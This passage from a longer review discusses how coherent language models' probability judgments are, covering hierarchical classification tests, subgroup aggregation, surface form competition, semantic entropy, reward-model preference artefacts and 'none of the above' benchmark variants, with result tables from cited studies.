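In the energy example, natural gas has a probability of 0.20, and coal and oil have 0.10 each. A coherent model would give "a fossil fuel" 0.40. It would give natural gas 0.50 when told that the source is a fossil fuel, because 0.40 × 0.50 equals the original 0.20. This product check resembles Luce's choice axiom, except that the group's probability comes from a separate question about a broad category.

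A model that passes the product check for every part also passes the sum check, but the reverse isn't true. If the model gave coal 0.20 in one version and natural gas 0.20 in the other, the fossil fuels could still total 0.40 in both.

Zhu and Griffiths (2024), in *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models*, applied checks of this kind to GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and two Llama 2 models, using 24 pairs of events about weather and politics. For example, the probability that a day is rainy or cold should equal the probability that it is rainy plus the probability that it is cold but not rainy. The models erred as people do, giving the parts probabilities that added up to more than the probability of the whole. Larger models made smaller errors, but none was fully coherent.

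Zhu and Griffiths suggest that the models behave as if they mix a few imagined cases with a prior centered on 0.5. This pulls each separate estimate toward 0.5. The average estimates then follow the same kind of formula as in Costello and Watts's memory model, so the average errors fit either explanation.

More recent models do better on the simplest checks. *Divergent Patterns of Probabilistic Reasoning in Humans and GPT-5* (Imannezhad, Pothos and Wills, 2026) reports that GPT-5's probabilities for an event and its opposite added up to almost exactly 1. But GPT-5 still sometimes committed the conjunction fallacy, giving "A and B" a higher probability than A alone. That fails the sum check, because the probabilities of "A and B" and "A and not B" should add up to the probability of A, and the first already exceeds it.

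### Choosing a broad category first

Software that sorts messages often works in two steps, choosing a department and then a specific topic. Saman Sarker Joy tested whether this gives the same result as choosing among all the topics at once in *Do System One Decisions Add Up?*, a September 2026 study of the decision models Jev and Laya. The 2,500 texts came from three datasets with broad and specific labels:

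- TREC, with 500 factual questions, 6 broad categories and 50 specific labels
- CLINC150, with 1,000 requests, 10 broad categories and 150 specific labels
- MASSIVE, with 1,000 commands to a voice assistant, 18 broad categories and 60 specific labels

For each text, Joy asked the model to choose a broad category, then separately to choose among all the specific labels. For each broad category, Joy also told the model to assume the text belonged there and choose among that category's labels. Joy asked the two models 72,000 questions in total. Joy then rebuilt each specific label's probability by multiplying the probability of its broad category by the label's share within that category.

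One TREC question was "How far is the service line from the net in tennis?" The right label is "distance", in the broad category "numeric". The two models gave these probabilities:

| | Jev | Laya |
|---|---|---|
| Distance, chosen from all 50 labels | 0.83 | 0.0001 |
| Total for all numeric labels in that list | 0.83 | 0.003 |
| Numeric, chosen from the 6 broad categories | 0.71 | 0.97 |
| Distance, assuming that the answer is numeric | 1.00 | 0.98 |
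| Distance, rebuilt from the two steps | 0.71 | 0.95 |

Jev's probabilities were slightly incoherent, but its top answer was "distance" both ways. Laya gave a probability close to 1 that the question was numeric, yet it gave "sport" a probability of 0.94 when all 50 labels were listed.

To measure disagreement on the sum check, Joy used total variation. With $u_k$ for a category's probability in the broad question and $a_k$ for the total of its labels in the direct question,

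$$\text{TV} = \frac{1}{2}\sum_k |u_k - a_k|.$$

This is the amount of probability that would have to move between categories to make the two answers agree. On the tennis question, it was 0.17 for Jev and 0.97 for Laya. The table gives the averages and the accuracy on the specific labels.

| Dataset | Model | Total variation | Same label both ways | Accuracy, direct | Accuracy, rebuilt | Change (points) |
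|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TREC | Jev | 0.219 | 70.6% | 72.2% | 60.4% | −11.8 |
| CLINC150 | Jev | 0.349 | 69.3% | 91.0% | 68.1% | −22.9 |
| MASSIVE | Jev | 0.257 | 75.7% | 83.3% | 66.9% | −16.4 |
| TREC | Laya | 0.424 | 36.0% | 28.8% | 34.4% | +5.6 |
| CLINC150 | Laya | 0.587 | 12.3% | 23.1% | 44.4% | +21.3 |
| MASSIVE | Laya | 0.689 | 18.4% | 23.8% | 33.0% | +9.2 |

Going through broad categories made Jev less accurate and Laya more accurate on all three datasets.

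Jev's losses on CLINC150 came mainly from the question about broad categories. When Jev chose a specific label directly, it was right for 91.0% of the texts, so its answers also fell in the right broad category at least that often. But when Joy asked for the broad category, Jev chose the right one for only 68.3% of the texts. Once it had the right category, it chose the right label 94.6% of the time.

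The request "can you help me pay my electricity bill" shows how this can happen. In the direct question, Jev gave the right label, "pay bill", a probability of 1.00. CLINC150 files that label under "banking", but in the broad question Jev ranked "utility" highest and gave "banking" 0.00. An electricity company is a utility in everyday English, but the dataset's "utility" category is for handy tools. Multiplying the two probabilities gave "pay bill" a score of zero, and the rebuilt answer was "calculator".

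Both of Jev's answers reflect reasonable readings of the words. The coherence checks rely on a category's name meaning the same as the list of its parts, which it didn't here. The results are therefore weaker evidence about what the model believes, although software that sorts requests in two steps would still make the mistake. Joy suggests varying only the category names, which would help distinguish the effect of confusing names from real incoherence.

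Laya probably improved because the steps gave it shorter lists. In CLINC150, it chose from 10 or 15 options at a time instead of 150, and its accuracy drops steeply on long lists. The rebuilt answers corrected 337 errors but were wrong on 124 of the 231 texts that Laya had originally got right.

Models that did well on broad categories did not always do well on the specific labels within them. On TREC, Laya chose the right broad category 89.2% of the time, compared with 76.6% for Jev. But when Laya had the right category, it chose the right specific label only 37.4% of the time.

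Other differences between the questions also contributed to the disagreement. Joy shuffled the options separately for each question, and reordering the full list of labels alone produced an average total variation of 0.45 to 0.55 in Laya's direct answers. Laya's software also sharpens its probabilities on lists of more than ten options, which can make its answers on long and short lists disagree. Order matters much less for Jev. In a check on 30 CLINC150 texts, reordering produced a total variation of 0.06, far below the 0.349 between its broad and direct answers.

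A pull toward equal shares also probably doesn't explain the CLINC150 results. Every broad category has 15 labels, so a pull of the same strength in both questions would give each category the same total. A more direct test of partition dependence would split one category and leave the rest of the list unchanged. Rajput and colleagues' paraphrase test on Jev is similar, and it found that a second line gave the category little advantage.

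Higher accuracy did not always bring better calibration. On MASSIVE, Laya's rebuilt answers were 9.2 points more accurate than its direct ones, but its expected calibration error (ECE) rose from 0.046 to 0.124. On CLINC150, its ECE fell from 0.160 to 0.080.

Many applications would look only inside the most probable category, but this shortcut can miss the best answer. Suppose one category has a probability of 0.55 and its best label has a 0.51 share of that, while another category has a probability of 0.45 and its best label has a 0.90 share. The shortcut picks a label with a probability of 0.28 and misses one with 0.41. Considering every category was at least slightly more accurate than the shortcut in all six combinations of model and dataset. The largest difference was for Laya on CLINC150, where accuracy was 44.4% with every category considered and 33.9% with the shortcut.

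### Estimates for a population and its subgroups

Splitting can also help a model estimate something about a whole population. Wolf, Kleine Buening and colleagues (2026), in *Partition, Prompt, Aggregate*, tested this in July 2026 on leading models. They divided a population in two, divided each half again, and continued until they had narrow subgroups. They described each subgroup to the model, collected its estimates, and averaged them, giving larger subgroups more weight:

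$$\text{overall estimate} = \sum_g w_g\, e_g.$$

Here $w_g$ is the share of the population in subgroup g, and $e_g$ is the estimate for that subgroup. Suppose a model estimates that 80% of city residents and 40% of rural residents support a policy. If three quarters of the population live in cities, those estimates imply 70% support overall. A coherent model would also estimate 70% when asked about the whole population.

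The models often failed this test. When Wolf and colleagues prompted models to answer as particular kinds of people, totals built from narrow subgroups were often closer to real human data than direct estimates were. This pattern, which they call the macro fallacy, held across different ways of dividing the population. They conclude that the models contain information about subgroups that their overall estimates don't reliably reflect. Prompting the model to implicitly consider subgroups recovered part of the benefit.

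### Seven frontier models

Wolf and colleagues' subgroups were explicit descriptions of people. In other problems, a model has to work out from evidence which of several hidden possibilities is true. *Latent Coherence* (Potash, October 2026) tested whether ordinary frontier models already give consistent probabilities in these problems, without the training penalty for inconsistency that the research group LawZero is using in a system it is developing.

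In one problem, several sources report on whether a textile plant will close. Some sources are careful and others careless, and the model sees how often each has been right before. It answers separate questions about whether the plant will close, whether a certain newspaper is careful, and whether the plant will close if that newspaper is careful or careless. The correct probabilities are 0.258 that the newspaper is careful, 0.114 for closure if it is careful, and 0.374 for closure if it is careless. Together they give

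$$0.258 \times 0.114 + 0.742 \times 0.374 = 0.307,$$

which is also the correct direct answer.

Potash measured the gap between a model's direct answer $\hat{P}$ and the combined answer D from its own pieces in log-odds:

$$r = \ln\frac{\hat{P}}{1-\hat{P}} - \ln\frac{D}{1-D}.$$

If a model's probabilities for the pieces combined to 0.307 but its direct answer was 0.35, the gap would be 0.20 in log-odds. Near a probability of one half, a log-odds gap of 0.1 is about 2.5 percentage points.

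A gap could come from unstable answers instead of inconsistent judgments. To separate the two, Potash asked some of the questions in three wordings, such as "What is the probability that…" and "How likely is it that…". Suppose the gaps on one problem are 0.5, −0.1 and −0.4. They average zero, so rewording noise could explain them. Gaps of 0.4, 0.5 and 0.3 on another problem point to a lasting inconsistency. An average of three wordings still contains some noise, so Potash subtracted it:

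$$\text{lasting gap} = \sqrt{\text{average of } \bar{r}^{\,2} - \frac{\sigma^2}{3}}.$$

Here $\bar{r}$ is a problem's mean gap over the three wordings, and σ² is the average variance between wordings. If the subtraction gives a negative number, the lasting gap counts as zero. All gaps and errors in the table are in log-odds. An asterisk marks a lasting gap whose 95% interval excludes zero.

| Model | Average gap | Rewording noise | Lasting gap | Error in direct answer | Reasoning tokens per answer |
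|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.08 | 0.16 | 0.08* | 0.34 | 400 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.12 | 0.34 | 0.00 | 0.38 | 500 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 0.15 | 0.30 | 0.27* | 0.37 | 16,900 |
| Grok 4.7 | 0.21 | 0.51 | 0.21 | 0.47 | 7,200 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.26 | 0.50 | 0.28* | 0.73 | 4,400 |
| GLM 5.3 | 0.26 | 0.53 | 0.11 | 0.41 | 6,700 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0.37 | 0.64 | 0.35* | 0.50 | 1,100 |

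GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 were nearly coherent, with average differences of 1.5 and 1.9 percentage points between their direct and combined answers. GLM and Gemini had the same average gap as each other, but more of Gemini's seemed to persist when the question was repeated, so asking again would help GLM more. That comparison is uncertain because the estimates of the persistent gaps use 83 checks per model and their intervals overlap.

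DeepSeek's lasting gap is larger than its average gap because the lasting gap is a kind of average that gives extra weight to large disagreements. DeepSeek was almost perfectly coherent on most problems but far off on a few.

The lasting gaps mostly varied from problem to problem, so a fixed correction to a model's answers would not remove them. All the models were nearly coherent when the synthetic problems stated every number. The gaps were largest when the target was a claim with several parts and the evidence used words such as "usually". On those problems, the average gap was 0.64 for Gemini and 0.80 for Haiku.

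Longer reasoning did not appear to make the models more coherent. The two most coherent models wrote the least, and when Potash compared different wordings of the same question, the wording that led to more reasoning did not lead to more coherent answers. The models' probabilities for a set of hidden possibilities almost always added up to 1, so a tester who checked only those totals would have missed the inconsistency.

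A model's direct answer can be wrong even when its figures for each part of the problem are right. In one problem about batteries, technicians had mostly used slow charging on the production line whose batteries tolerated it better. Potash asked what share of all the batteries would keep most of their capacity if every one were charged slowly. DeepSeek answered 67.35%, which was the share among the batteries that technicians had actually charged slowly. Its own figures for the two production lines combined to 60.5%, the correct answer.

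Larger gaps went with larger errors in every model, with rank correlations of 0.40 to 0.62. When the gap was above 0.5, the direct answer's average error was two to five times as large as when the gap was below 0.1. Some of this relationship is automatic, because two answers that disagree can't both be right. The gap is still useful, since software can calculate it without the correct answer.

The gap doesn't show which answer to trust. On problems with large gaps, Gemini's combined answers tended to be closer to the truth than its direct ones, but for Haiku and DeepSeek the direct answers tended to be closer. Across all problems, the combined answer was closer only 39% to 49% of the time, depending on the model. So the advantage Wolf and colleagues found for subgroup estimates doesn't apply to every kind of split.

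## Different wordings counted as different answers

When a model answers without preset options, every distinct string of text can count as a separate answer. Suppose someone asks a weak model for the capital of France, and it gives "Paris" a probability of 0.35, "It is Paris" 0.25 and "Lyon" 0.40. The most probable string is "Lyon", although the two Paris answers total 0.60. The entropy is 1.08 nats over the three strings but 0.67 over the two cities. The model's apparent choice and uncertainty therefore depend on whether the tester counts strings or meanings.

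### Surface form competition

Holtzman, West and colleagues (2021), in *Surface Form Competition*, named this problem after the "surface forms", or wordings, that compete for probability. They studied cloze scoring, where the prompt leaves out the options. One question asks what a person should use to submerge himself in water, and the options are a coffee cup, a whirlpool bath, a cup and a puddle. "Bathtub" is a natural reply, but its probability doesn't count toward "Whirlpool bath", so "Puddle" can get the highest score. In another example, GPT-3 correctly ranked "USA" above "Canada" as the most populous country in North America, but ranked "Canada" above "U.S. of A."

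The paper's remedy refines the usual cloze correction for common phrases. It divides an option's probability after the question by its probability after a neutral phrase, such as "the answer is:". "Whirlpool bath" is rare after either text, so its rarity largely cancels out. For the largest GPT-3 model, the correction raised accuracy from 61.0% to 66.7% on CommonsenseQA, the source of the bath question, and from 33.2% to 58.0% on a science test. On HellaSwag, it lowered accuracy from 57.6% to 53.5%.

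Holtzman and colleagues checked that competition caused the low scores by reversing a set of questions about causes and effects. Instead of comparing "it was crowded" with "it was 3 AM" as endings to "The bar closed because", they measured how probable "the bar closed" was after each reason. The model then scores the same string every time, so different wordings can't compete for probability. Changing "3 AM" to "3:30AM" lowered the answer's log-probability from about −16 to −20 in the original question but made no difference in the reversed one.

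Holtzman and colleagues conclude that competition was the main cause. Their accuracy figures support this only weakly, because reversing the questions raised uncorrected accuracy for four models, left it unchanged for one, and lowered it for three, including the largest.

### Putting more probability on the listed options

Wiegreffe, Finlayson and colleagues (2023), in *Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy*, worked out when competition can change a model's choice. Other wordings can hold at most the probability that falls outside the listed options. If that is less than the gap between the top two options, the choice is safe:

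$$1 - \sum_{k} P(\text{option } k) < P(\text{first}) - P(\text{second}).$$

For example, if "Whirlpool bath" has 0.55 and "Puddle" has 0.35, only 0.10 is left. Even if all of that belonged to synonyms for "Puddle", the total for "Puddle" would be 0.45, still below 0.55.

Showing the answer options in the prompt is a simple way to make a model put more probability on them. Wiegreffe and colleagues tested six models on three benchmarks. When the prompt included lettered options and one solved example, every model put nearly all its probability on the listed answers.

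Accuracy didn't always rise with the total probability on the options. On MMLU, the rank correlation between the two was 0.98 for text-davinci-003, a leading model at the time, but −0.84 for both OPT 30B and GPT-3 curie, which were trained only to predict text. Those two models did best with the bare question, which looks most like ordinary text.

Accuracy and the total probability on the options can diverge because accuracy depends only on which option ranks first. The list of options mostly shows a model which strings are acceptable, while the question helps it choose among them. Adding the question to an MMLU prompt raised the total probability on the options by only about 3 points on average but raised accuracy by about 12.

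Competition between wordings still occurs in newer models when they answer without a list of options. In *Hallucination as Commitment Failure*, Yeom, Sok and colleagues (2026) examined the first token of short answers. In one case, the right answer was Saint Basil's Cathedral, and tokens that could begin one of its names had a total probability of 0.501. This was split mainly among "Saint" (0.244), "C" (0.131) and "St" (0.115), so the model instead began with "Mos", which had a probability of 0.312.

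Yeom and colleagues found this kind of splitting mostly in small models and in models without instruction tuning, the further training that teaches a model to follow requests. They also looked at cases where large instruction-tuned models began with a wrong token even though the right answer had a probability of at least 0.2. In these cases, nearly all of the right answer's probability was on one token, and the wrong token had about 1.5 times as much on average. Adding up the probabilities of the different wordings would therefore not usually have corrected the mistake.

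### Semantic entropy, step by step

Semantic entropy measures uncertainty over meanings instead of strings. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, used it to detect what they call confabulations, wrong answers that vary arbitrarily from one attempt to the next. The method has three steps:

1. Ask the model the same question several times, with random sampling so that its replies can differ. Farquhar and colleagues used ten replies for most of their tests.
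2. Group the replies that mean the same. A second model judges whether one reply entails another, meaning that if the first is true, the second must be too. Two replies belong together only if each entails the other. The judge also sees the question, since "Paris" makes a complete claim only in context.
3. Add up the probabilities of the replies in each group, rescale the totals to sum to 1, and compute the entropy over the groups instead of over options.

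If the model's probabilities aren't available, the tester can use each group's share of the replies instead, which worked about as well. For example, ten replies about the capital of France might be:

| Reply | Times given | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Paris | 3 | Paris |
| It is Paris | 2 | Paris |
| The capital of France is Paris | 2 | Paris |
| Paris, France | 1 | Paris |
| France's capital is Paris | 1 | Paris |
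| Lyon | 1 | Lyon |

The six strings have shares of 0.3, 0.2, 0.2, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1, which gives an entropy of 1.70 nats. The two meanings have shares of 0.9 and 0.1, which gives 0.33 nats. If the six strings had named six different cities, the entropy would have been 1.70 nats whether calculated over strings or meanings.

Farquhar and colleagues tested how well semantic entropy identifies wrong answers, using AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen wrong answer has a higher uncertainty score than a randomly chosen right one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. Across 30 combinations of model and task, semantic entropy averaged 0.790, compared with 0.691 for entropy over strings. The models, including Llama 2 and Falcon, are now old.

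### "Paris" or "France"

The result depends on how finely the tester draws the groups. Suppose a model answers a question about where a painter died with "Paris" five times, "France" three times and "Lyon" twice. "Paris" entails "France", but "France" doesn't entail "Paris", so the two-way rule separates them. Other rules give other results:

| Grouping | Group sizes | Entropy (nats) |
|---|---|---|
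| Two-way entailment | 5, 3, 2 | 1.03 |
| "France" joins "Paris" | 8, 2 | 0.50 |
| "France" joins "Lyon" | 5, 5 | 0.69 |
| By country | 10 | 0 |

The two middle rows show why one-way entailment isn't enough. "France" is compatible with both cities, but the cities are incompatible with each other, so the group "France" joins could depend on which reply came first.

How much detail an answer needs depends on the purpose of the question. Someone planning to visit the grave needs to know the city, which is unnecessary for a census of painters by country. Farquhar and colleagues describe a real case in which the question was when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service. Some replies gave 1 October 1998 and others only 1998. The method counted these as different answers and wrongly flagged the answer as a likely confabulation, though the reference answer gave only the year.

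Even written rules can leave it unclear whether two answers count as the same. *Calibrated?* (2026), a study of medical questions, tells its grouping model to group answers that recommend the same drug or drug class and to separate answers that recommend different drugs or classes. Two different drugs from the same class fit both instructions. The study acknowledges that several groupings may be valid.

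Calibration also depends on the grouping. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) defines a model's confidence as the share of its replies that fall in the largest group. In the painter example, confidence is 50% when replies are grouped by two-way entailment and 100% when they are grouped by country. The grouping also changes what counts as a correct answer, so a model can be calibrated under one grouping but not another.

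In more than 650 experiments, Nakkiran and colleagues found that base models, which have learned only to predict text, were usually well calibrated when they answered directly and wordings with the same meaning were grouped as one answer. They propose that training corrects simple errors in confidence. If a model were right only 60% of the time when its most likely group held 70% of the probability, lowering the probability of every wording in that group would improve its predictions. Training can make this correction only if the model can predict, before it starts writing, which group its answer will fall into.

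That condition often fails when a model reasons first, because the answer emerges only at the end. On school mathematics problems, base models that reasoned step by step were underconfident. Their most common answer was almost always right, but its share of the replies was lower than their accuracy. Many instruction-tuned models were overconfident.

### Errors in the grouping step

Splitting one answer into several groups makes a model look more uncertain than it is, and merging different answers makes it look more certain. *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models* (2026) cites audits in which language-model judges grouped short factual answers with about 94% accuracy. Their most common error was putting wordy refusals into separate groups. In *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* (2025), entailment grouping agreed with human annotators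 on only roughly four pairs in five.

Smaller models built specifically to judge entailment can do much worse. In *Semantic Uncertainty Quantification Needs Factual Equivalence*, Hoche, Guimard and Franchi (2026) tested one on 1,000 pairs of correct answers, such as "It is Paris." and a much longer sentence naming the same city. The average similarity score was only 0.29, though the two answers in each pair agreed. A general sentence-similarity model made the opposite mistake, giving an average score of 0.91 to pairs that shared most of their words but contradicted each other.

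Hoche and colleagues trained a replacement on replies from Llama-3.1-8B. It learned to place two correct replies to a question close together and a correct and an incorrect reply far apart. Using it to group replies raised semantic entropy's average AUROC from 0.610 to 0.726 over 18 combinations of model and dataset. That starting point was low, though, and a capable language-model judge may already provide some of the improvement. Farquhar and colleagues had reached 0.790 with GPT-3.5 as the judge, although they tested other models and mostly other datasets.

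Grouping very short answers by meaning can even make results worse. *Anchor and Check* (2026) compared entailment grouping with exact text matching on two sets of factual questions. Entailment grouping lowered the AUROC of every method based on agreement between answers, by 1.1 to 2.6 points. Of 200 merged pairs checked, 8% clearly should not have been merged. Short answers vary less in wording, so merging them helps less, and wrong merges probably matter more.

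The number of replies also matters, because a small sample can miss rarer meanings. *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026) reports that the standard estimates of semantic entropy are too low for this kind of measurement. It also describes a method that turns the groups into options in a multiple-choice question and uses the model's probability for each. This method doesn't rely on reply counts, but it could bring back the effects of option order and irrelevant options.

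### Wrong answers that don't vary

Low semantic entropy means a model keeps giving the same answer, which may still be wrong. Farquhar and colleagues state that their method cannot detect consistent errors. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) shows the effect of this limitation on TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions. Average semantic entropy was 0.060 for right answers and 0.115 for wrong ones, and the AUROC was only 0.58. The experiment used five replies per question and a sampling setting that reduced variation, which may have made the method look weaker.

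Larger models may make more of these errors. Yeom and colleagues examined cases where a model began with a wrong token despite giving the right answer substantial probability. In these cases, the wrong token's average probability rose from 0.31 in the smallest instruction-tuned Qwen model to 0.57 in the largest, but stayed near 0.30 in base models. A model that puts more probability on one wrong answer will repeat it more often, so asking again is less likely to expose the mistake.

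Comparing answers across prompts and models may work better than semantic entropy. In *Anchor and Check*, a method that did this had an AUROC 2.3 points higher than semantic entropy with ten replies. Semantic entropy did no better there with ten replies than with five. Much of the evidence on newer models comes from fairly small ones, including the six that Hoche and colleagues tested, so it is a weak guide to how well the method works on the strongest models of late 2026.

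### "Dog", "cat" and "feline"

Models of human preference can also count wordings as separate answers. Developers often train chatbots with a reward model, which learns from people's choices to score each response. The usual formula turns these scores into choice probabilities with a softmax, so it assumes independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA).

In the pet example from *RLHF and IIA*, "dog" and "cat" have equal scores, so the formula gives each a probability of 1/2. Adding "feline" with the same score gives all three a probability of 1/3, as if a sixth of the population had stopped preferring dogs. A model that divides people into dog lovers and cat lovers keeps "dog" at 1/2 and gives "cat" and "feline" 1/4 each.

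Training uses the formula in reverse, to infer scores from choices. Suppose 60% of people prefer idea A and 40% prefer idea B. If people choose between two wordings of A and one of B, the wordings of A get 30% each and B gets 40%. The formula then gives B a higher score than either wording of A, by ln(0.40/0.30) = 0.29. With one wording of each, it correctly puts A ahead by ln(0.60/0.40) = 0.41.

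The researchers reproduced this with answers to a single question, whether Oppenheimer won a Nobel Prize. GPT-4 stood in for the human judges and picked a GPT-4 answer about 70% of the time. A reward model trained on pairs of one GPT-3.5 answer and one GPT-4 answer predicted the preferred answer in about 70% of test cases. When the training data instead consisted of sets of one GPT-3.5 answer and three similar GPT-4 answers, the model's accuracy fell below 50%, and it wrongly favored GPT-3.5.

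Using pairs doesn't protect every training method. One alternative uses the log-probability of a whole response as its score, so an idea's total probability grows with the number of ways to express it. In the researchers' simplified example, 60% of people prefer idea A, which has ten wordings, and idea B has n. After training on enough pairs, the chance that the model expresses A approaches

$$P(A) = \frac{15}{15 + n}.$$

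A's share is 60% with ten wordings of B, which matches people's preferences, but 13% with a hundred. The researchers expect this effect to favor ideas that take longer to express, since a longer message can usually be worded in more ways.

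## Replacing the right answer with "none of the above"

A model can often answer a multiple-choice question by picking the option that looks best, without being sure it is right. Testers can prevent this by replacing the correct answer with "none of the above". The energy question would then offer coal (A), oil (B), none of the above (C) and natural gas (D). To be correct, the model has to reject all three sources instead of choosing the closest.

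Rejecting every distractor is harder than picking the best option, even with the same knowledge. Suppose a model judges each option separately and wrongly accepts a distractor 15% of the time. It will reject all three only 0.85³ = 61% of the time. In the original question, the model could find a distractor acceptable and still be right, as long as solar looked better.

Replacing the right answer with "none of the above" doesn't work for every question. If a question asks which listed energy source emits the least carbon, deleting solar makes natural gas the right answer. Unless someone checks the altered questions, a test may mark some sensible answers wrong. For *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, a clinician checked 100 altered medical questions, and the researchers kept the 68 where "None of the other answers" was correct.

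### How far accuracy falls

Sánchez Salido, Gonzalo and Marco (2025), in *None of the Others*, made this change to 13,346 MMLU questions and to 950 questions from UNED-Access 2024, a set of Spanish university-entrance exams that has never been public. Professional translators had translated the MMLU questions into Spanish and the UNED-Access questions into English. The table shows some of the English results. The drop is the share of its original accuracy that each model lost.

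| Model | MMLU, original (%) | MMLU, "none" correct (%) | Drop, MMLU | Drop, UNED-Access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-70B | 72 | 60 | 17% | 10% |
| o3-mini | 89 | 65 | 27% | 16% |
| GPT-4o | 84 | 58 | 31% | 19% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 86 | 40 | 53% | 39% |
| Llama-3-70B | 78 | 30 | 62% | 45% |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 66 | 9 | 86% | 81% |
| Leniachat-Gemma-2B | 32 | 3 | 91% | 93% |

A model with a small drop in accuracy can still perform poorly. Llama-2-7B lost only 28% of its accuracy on MMLU, but it fell from 40% to 29%, barely above chance.

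Tam, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *None of the Above, Less of the Right*, tested 28 models on MMLU questions that GPT-4o had judged suitable for the change. Average accuracy fell from 73.8% to 35.0% when "none of the above" replaced the right answer, even though the prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning. When it replaced a wrong option instead, average accuracy was 67.4%.

People also find questions harder when "none of the above" is the correct answer. In a classroom experiment cited by Tam and colleagues, students' average score fell from 61.4% to 41.8% on such questions. The models lost about twice as many points, but on different questions.

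### Memory or a harder task

Sánchez Salido and colleagues interpret the drop as evidence of memorization. A model that saw the question in training would link it to the original answer and fail when that answer is missing. If so, the drop should be larger on public tests than on private ones, and in a test's original language than in translation, because models are more likely to have seen public tests and original-language versions.

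The average drop was indeed larger on the public MMLU (57%) than on the private exams (50%), but the two sets also differ in subjects and number of options. Contrary to the paper's abstract, the drop was slightly larger in translation than in the original language. On MMLU, it was 56.9% in the original English and 58.4% in Spanish. On the private exams, it was 49.8% in the original Spanish and 50.2% in English.

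Memorization could even help, because a student who remembers that the answer was solar and can't find it on the list has a good reason to choose "none of the above". Memorization would cause the drop only if the model could recognize the original answer on the list but couldn't recall it once it was removed.

Alternatively, rejecting every option may be harder, and models may have learned to treat "none" as a wrong answer. If so, the drops should be smaller where a model can work out the answer without the options. Tam and colleagues found drops of 18% in college mathematics and 20% in high-school mathematics, compared with 66% in business ethics.

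A learned expectation would also explain scores below chance. A model that had only lost its cue and guessed at random would score about 25% on four-option questions. GPT-3.5-Turbo scored 9%, which means that it avoided "none" or strongly favored particular wrong answers.

Training can change this expectation. Tam and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B on its own right and wrong answers to questions with and without "none of the above". Accuracy when "none" was correct rose from 28.5% to 57.7%, while accuracy on ordinary questions barely changed. But when "none" was a distractor, accuracy fell from 64.1% to 54.7%, so part of the gain came from choosing "none" more often, whether or not it was right. The average accuracy across the two kinds of "none" question still rose by about ten points, so the model also got better at telling when "none" was correct.

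The other options strongly affect how often models choose "none", so reluctance to choose it can't be the whole explanation. Munot (2026), in *When Multiple Choices Are Correct*, gave three decision models lists whose only correct option was "none of the above". When the distractors were drawn at random from elsewhere in the dataset, the models chose "none" on 93 to 100% of lists. With each question's own distractors, they chose it on 79 to 88% of lists when the task was to find relevant passages, but on only 7 to 37% when it was to identify which articles of a human-rights convention a case violated.

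Taken together, these results favor the harder-task explanation. Memorization may contribute to the drop on public tests, but the drop alone can't measure it.

### No right option and no "none"

Góral, Wiśnios and colleagues (2025), in *Wait, that's not an option*, offered models neither the right answer nor "none of the above". One question was "What is 0 + 0?", with the options 1 and 4, and the model was told to respond only with A or B. A model passed if it pointed out that neither option was right or gave the correct answer. Some prompts warned that the answer might be missing, some gave no hint, and some required a choice. The last column of the table shows accuracy when one of the two options was correct.

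| Model | Warned | No hint | Told to choose | One option correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.9% | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| o1-mini | 39.0% | 41.8% | 18.2% | 100% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 99.0% | 0.1% | 0% | 100% |
| Llama 3.1-405B | 100% | 42.5% | 91.5% | 94.5% |
| Qwen2-Math-7B, base | 100% | 99.0% | 95.5% | 100% |
| Qwen2-Math-7B, after preference training | 53.0% | 16.0% | 16.0% | 89.1% |

GPT-4o could clearly do the arithmetic, so its failures weren't due to a lack of knowledge. The test measures obedience as well as judgment, since a model that replies "A" is following a direct instruction. This may explain why the base version of Qwen2-Math-7B, which has had less training in following instructions, did better. A warning can also make a large difference, as it did when it raised Claude's score from 0.1% to 99%.

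Góral and colleagues also gave 50 people 27 ordinary questions and three with no right option. On average, people got 26.5 of the ordinary questions right and noticed 2.02 of the three trick questions. Fourteen people noticed none of the trick questions. The other 36 noticed 101 of a possible 108, so at least 29 of them must have noticed all three. These counts contradict the paper's conclusion that over 80% struggled. Most people seem to have either followed the instruction throughout or challenged it every time.

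A hint that no option is correct can also make a model reject correct options. *Quantifying LLM Biases Across Instruction Boundary in Mixed Question Forms* (Ling, Liu and colleagues, 2025) deleted the right answer from common-sense questions and mixed them with ordinary ones. When the prompt explained that a question might have no correct option, GPT-3.5-turbo detected 12% of the missing answers. When the user suggested that none was correct, it detected all of them, but its accuracy on ordinary questions fell from 62% to 11%. For Gemini 2.0 Flash, the same suggestion raised detection from 18% to 85% and lowered accuracy on ordinary questions from 85% to 65%.

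Models can also remain confident when every option is wrong. Munot's decision models gave their top choice an average probability of 0.49 to 0.87 when no option was correct. *When No Answer Is Correct* (2026) reports that six models answering questions about videos were nearly as confident after the right answer was removed. The six models gave "none of the above" almost no probability when it was listed.

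### Results from 2026

Eltahir, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Your Benchmark Is Not Saturated*, deleted the right answer from two in every five questions about long passages. They allowed "none" in three ways: as a listed option, only in the instructions, or as an answer when the model matched five questions to one shared list. The middle columns show how often models answered a question whose right answer was missing. The last column shows how often models wrongly chose a listed "none" on an answerable question.

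| Model | Listed option | Instructions only | Shared list | Wrongly chose "none" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 10% | 12% | 17% | 18% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 24% | 30% | 70% | 16% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 44% | 57% | 88% | 13% |
| Qwen3-32B | 52% | 78% | 99% | 11% |
| Qwen3-8B | 46% | 98% | 100% | 19% |

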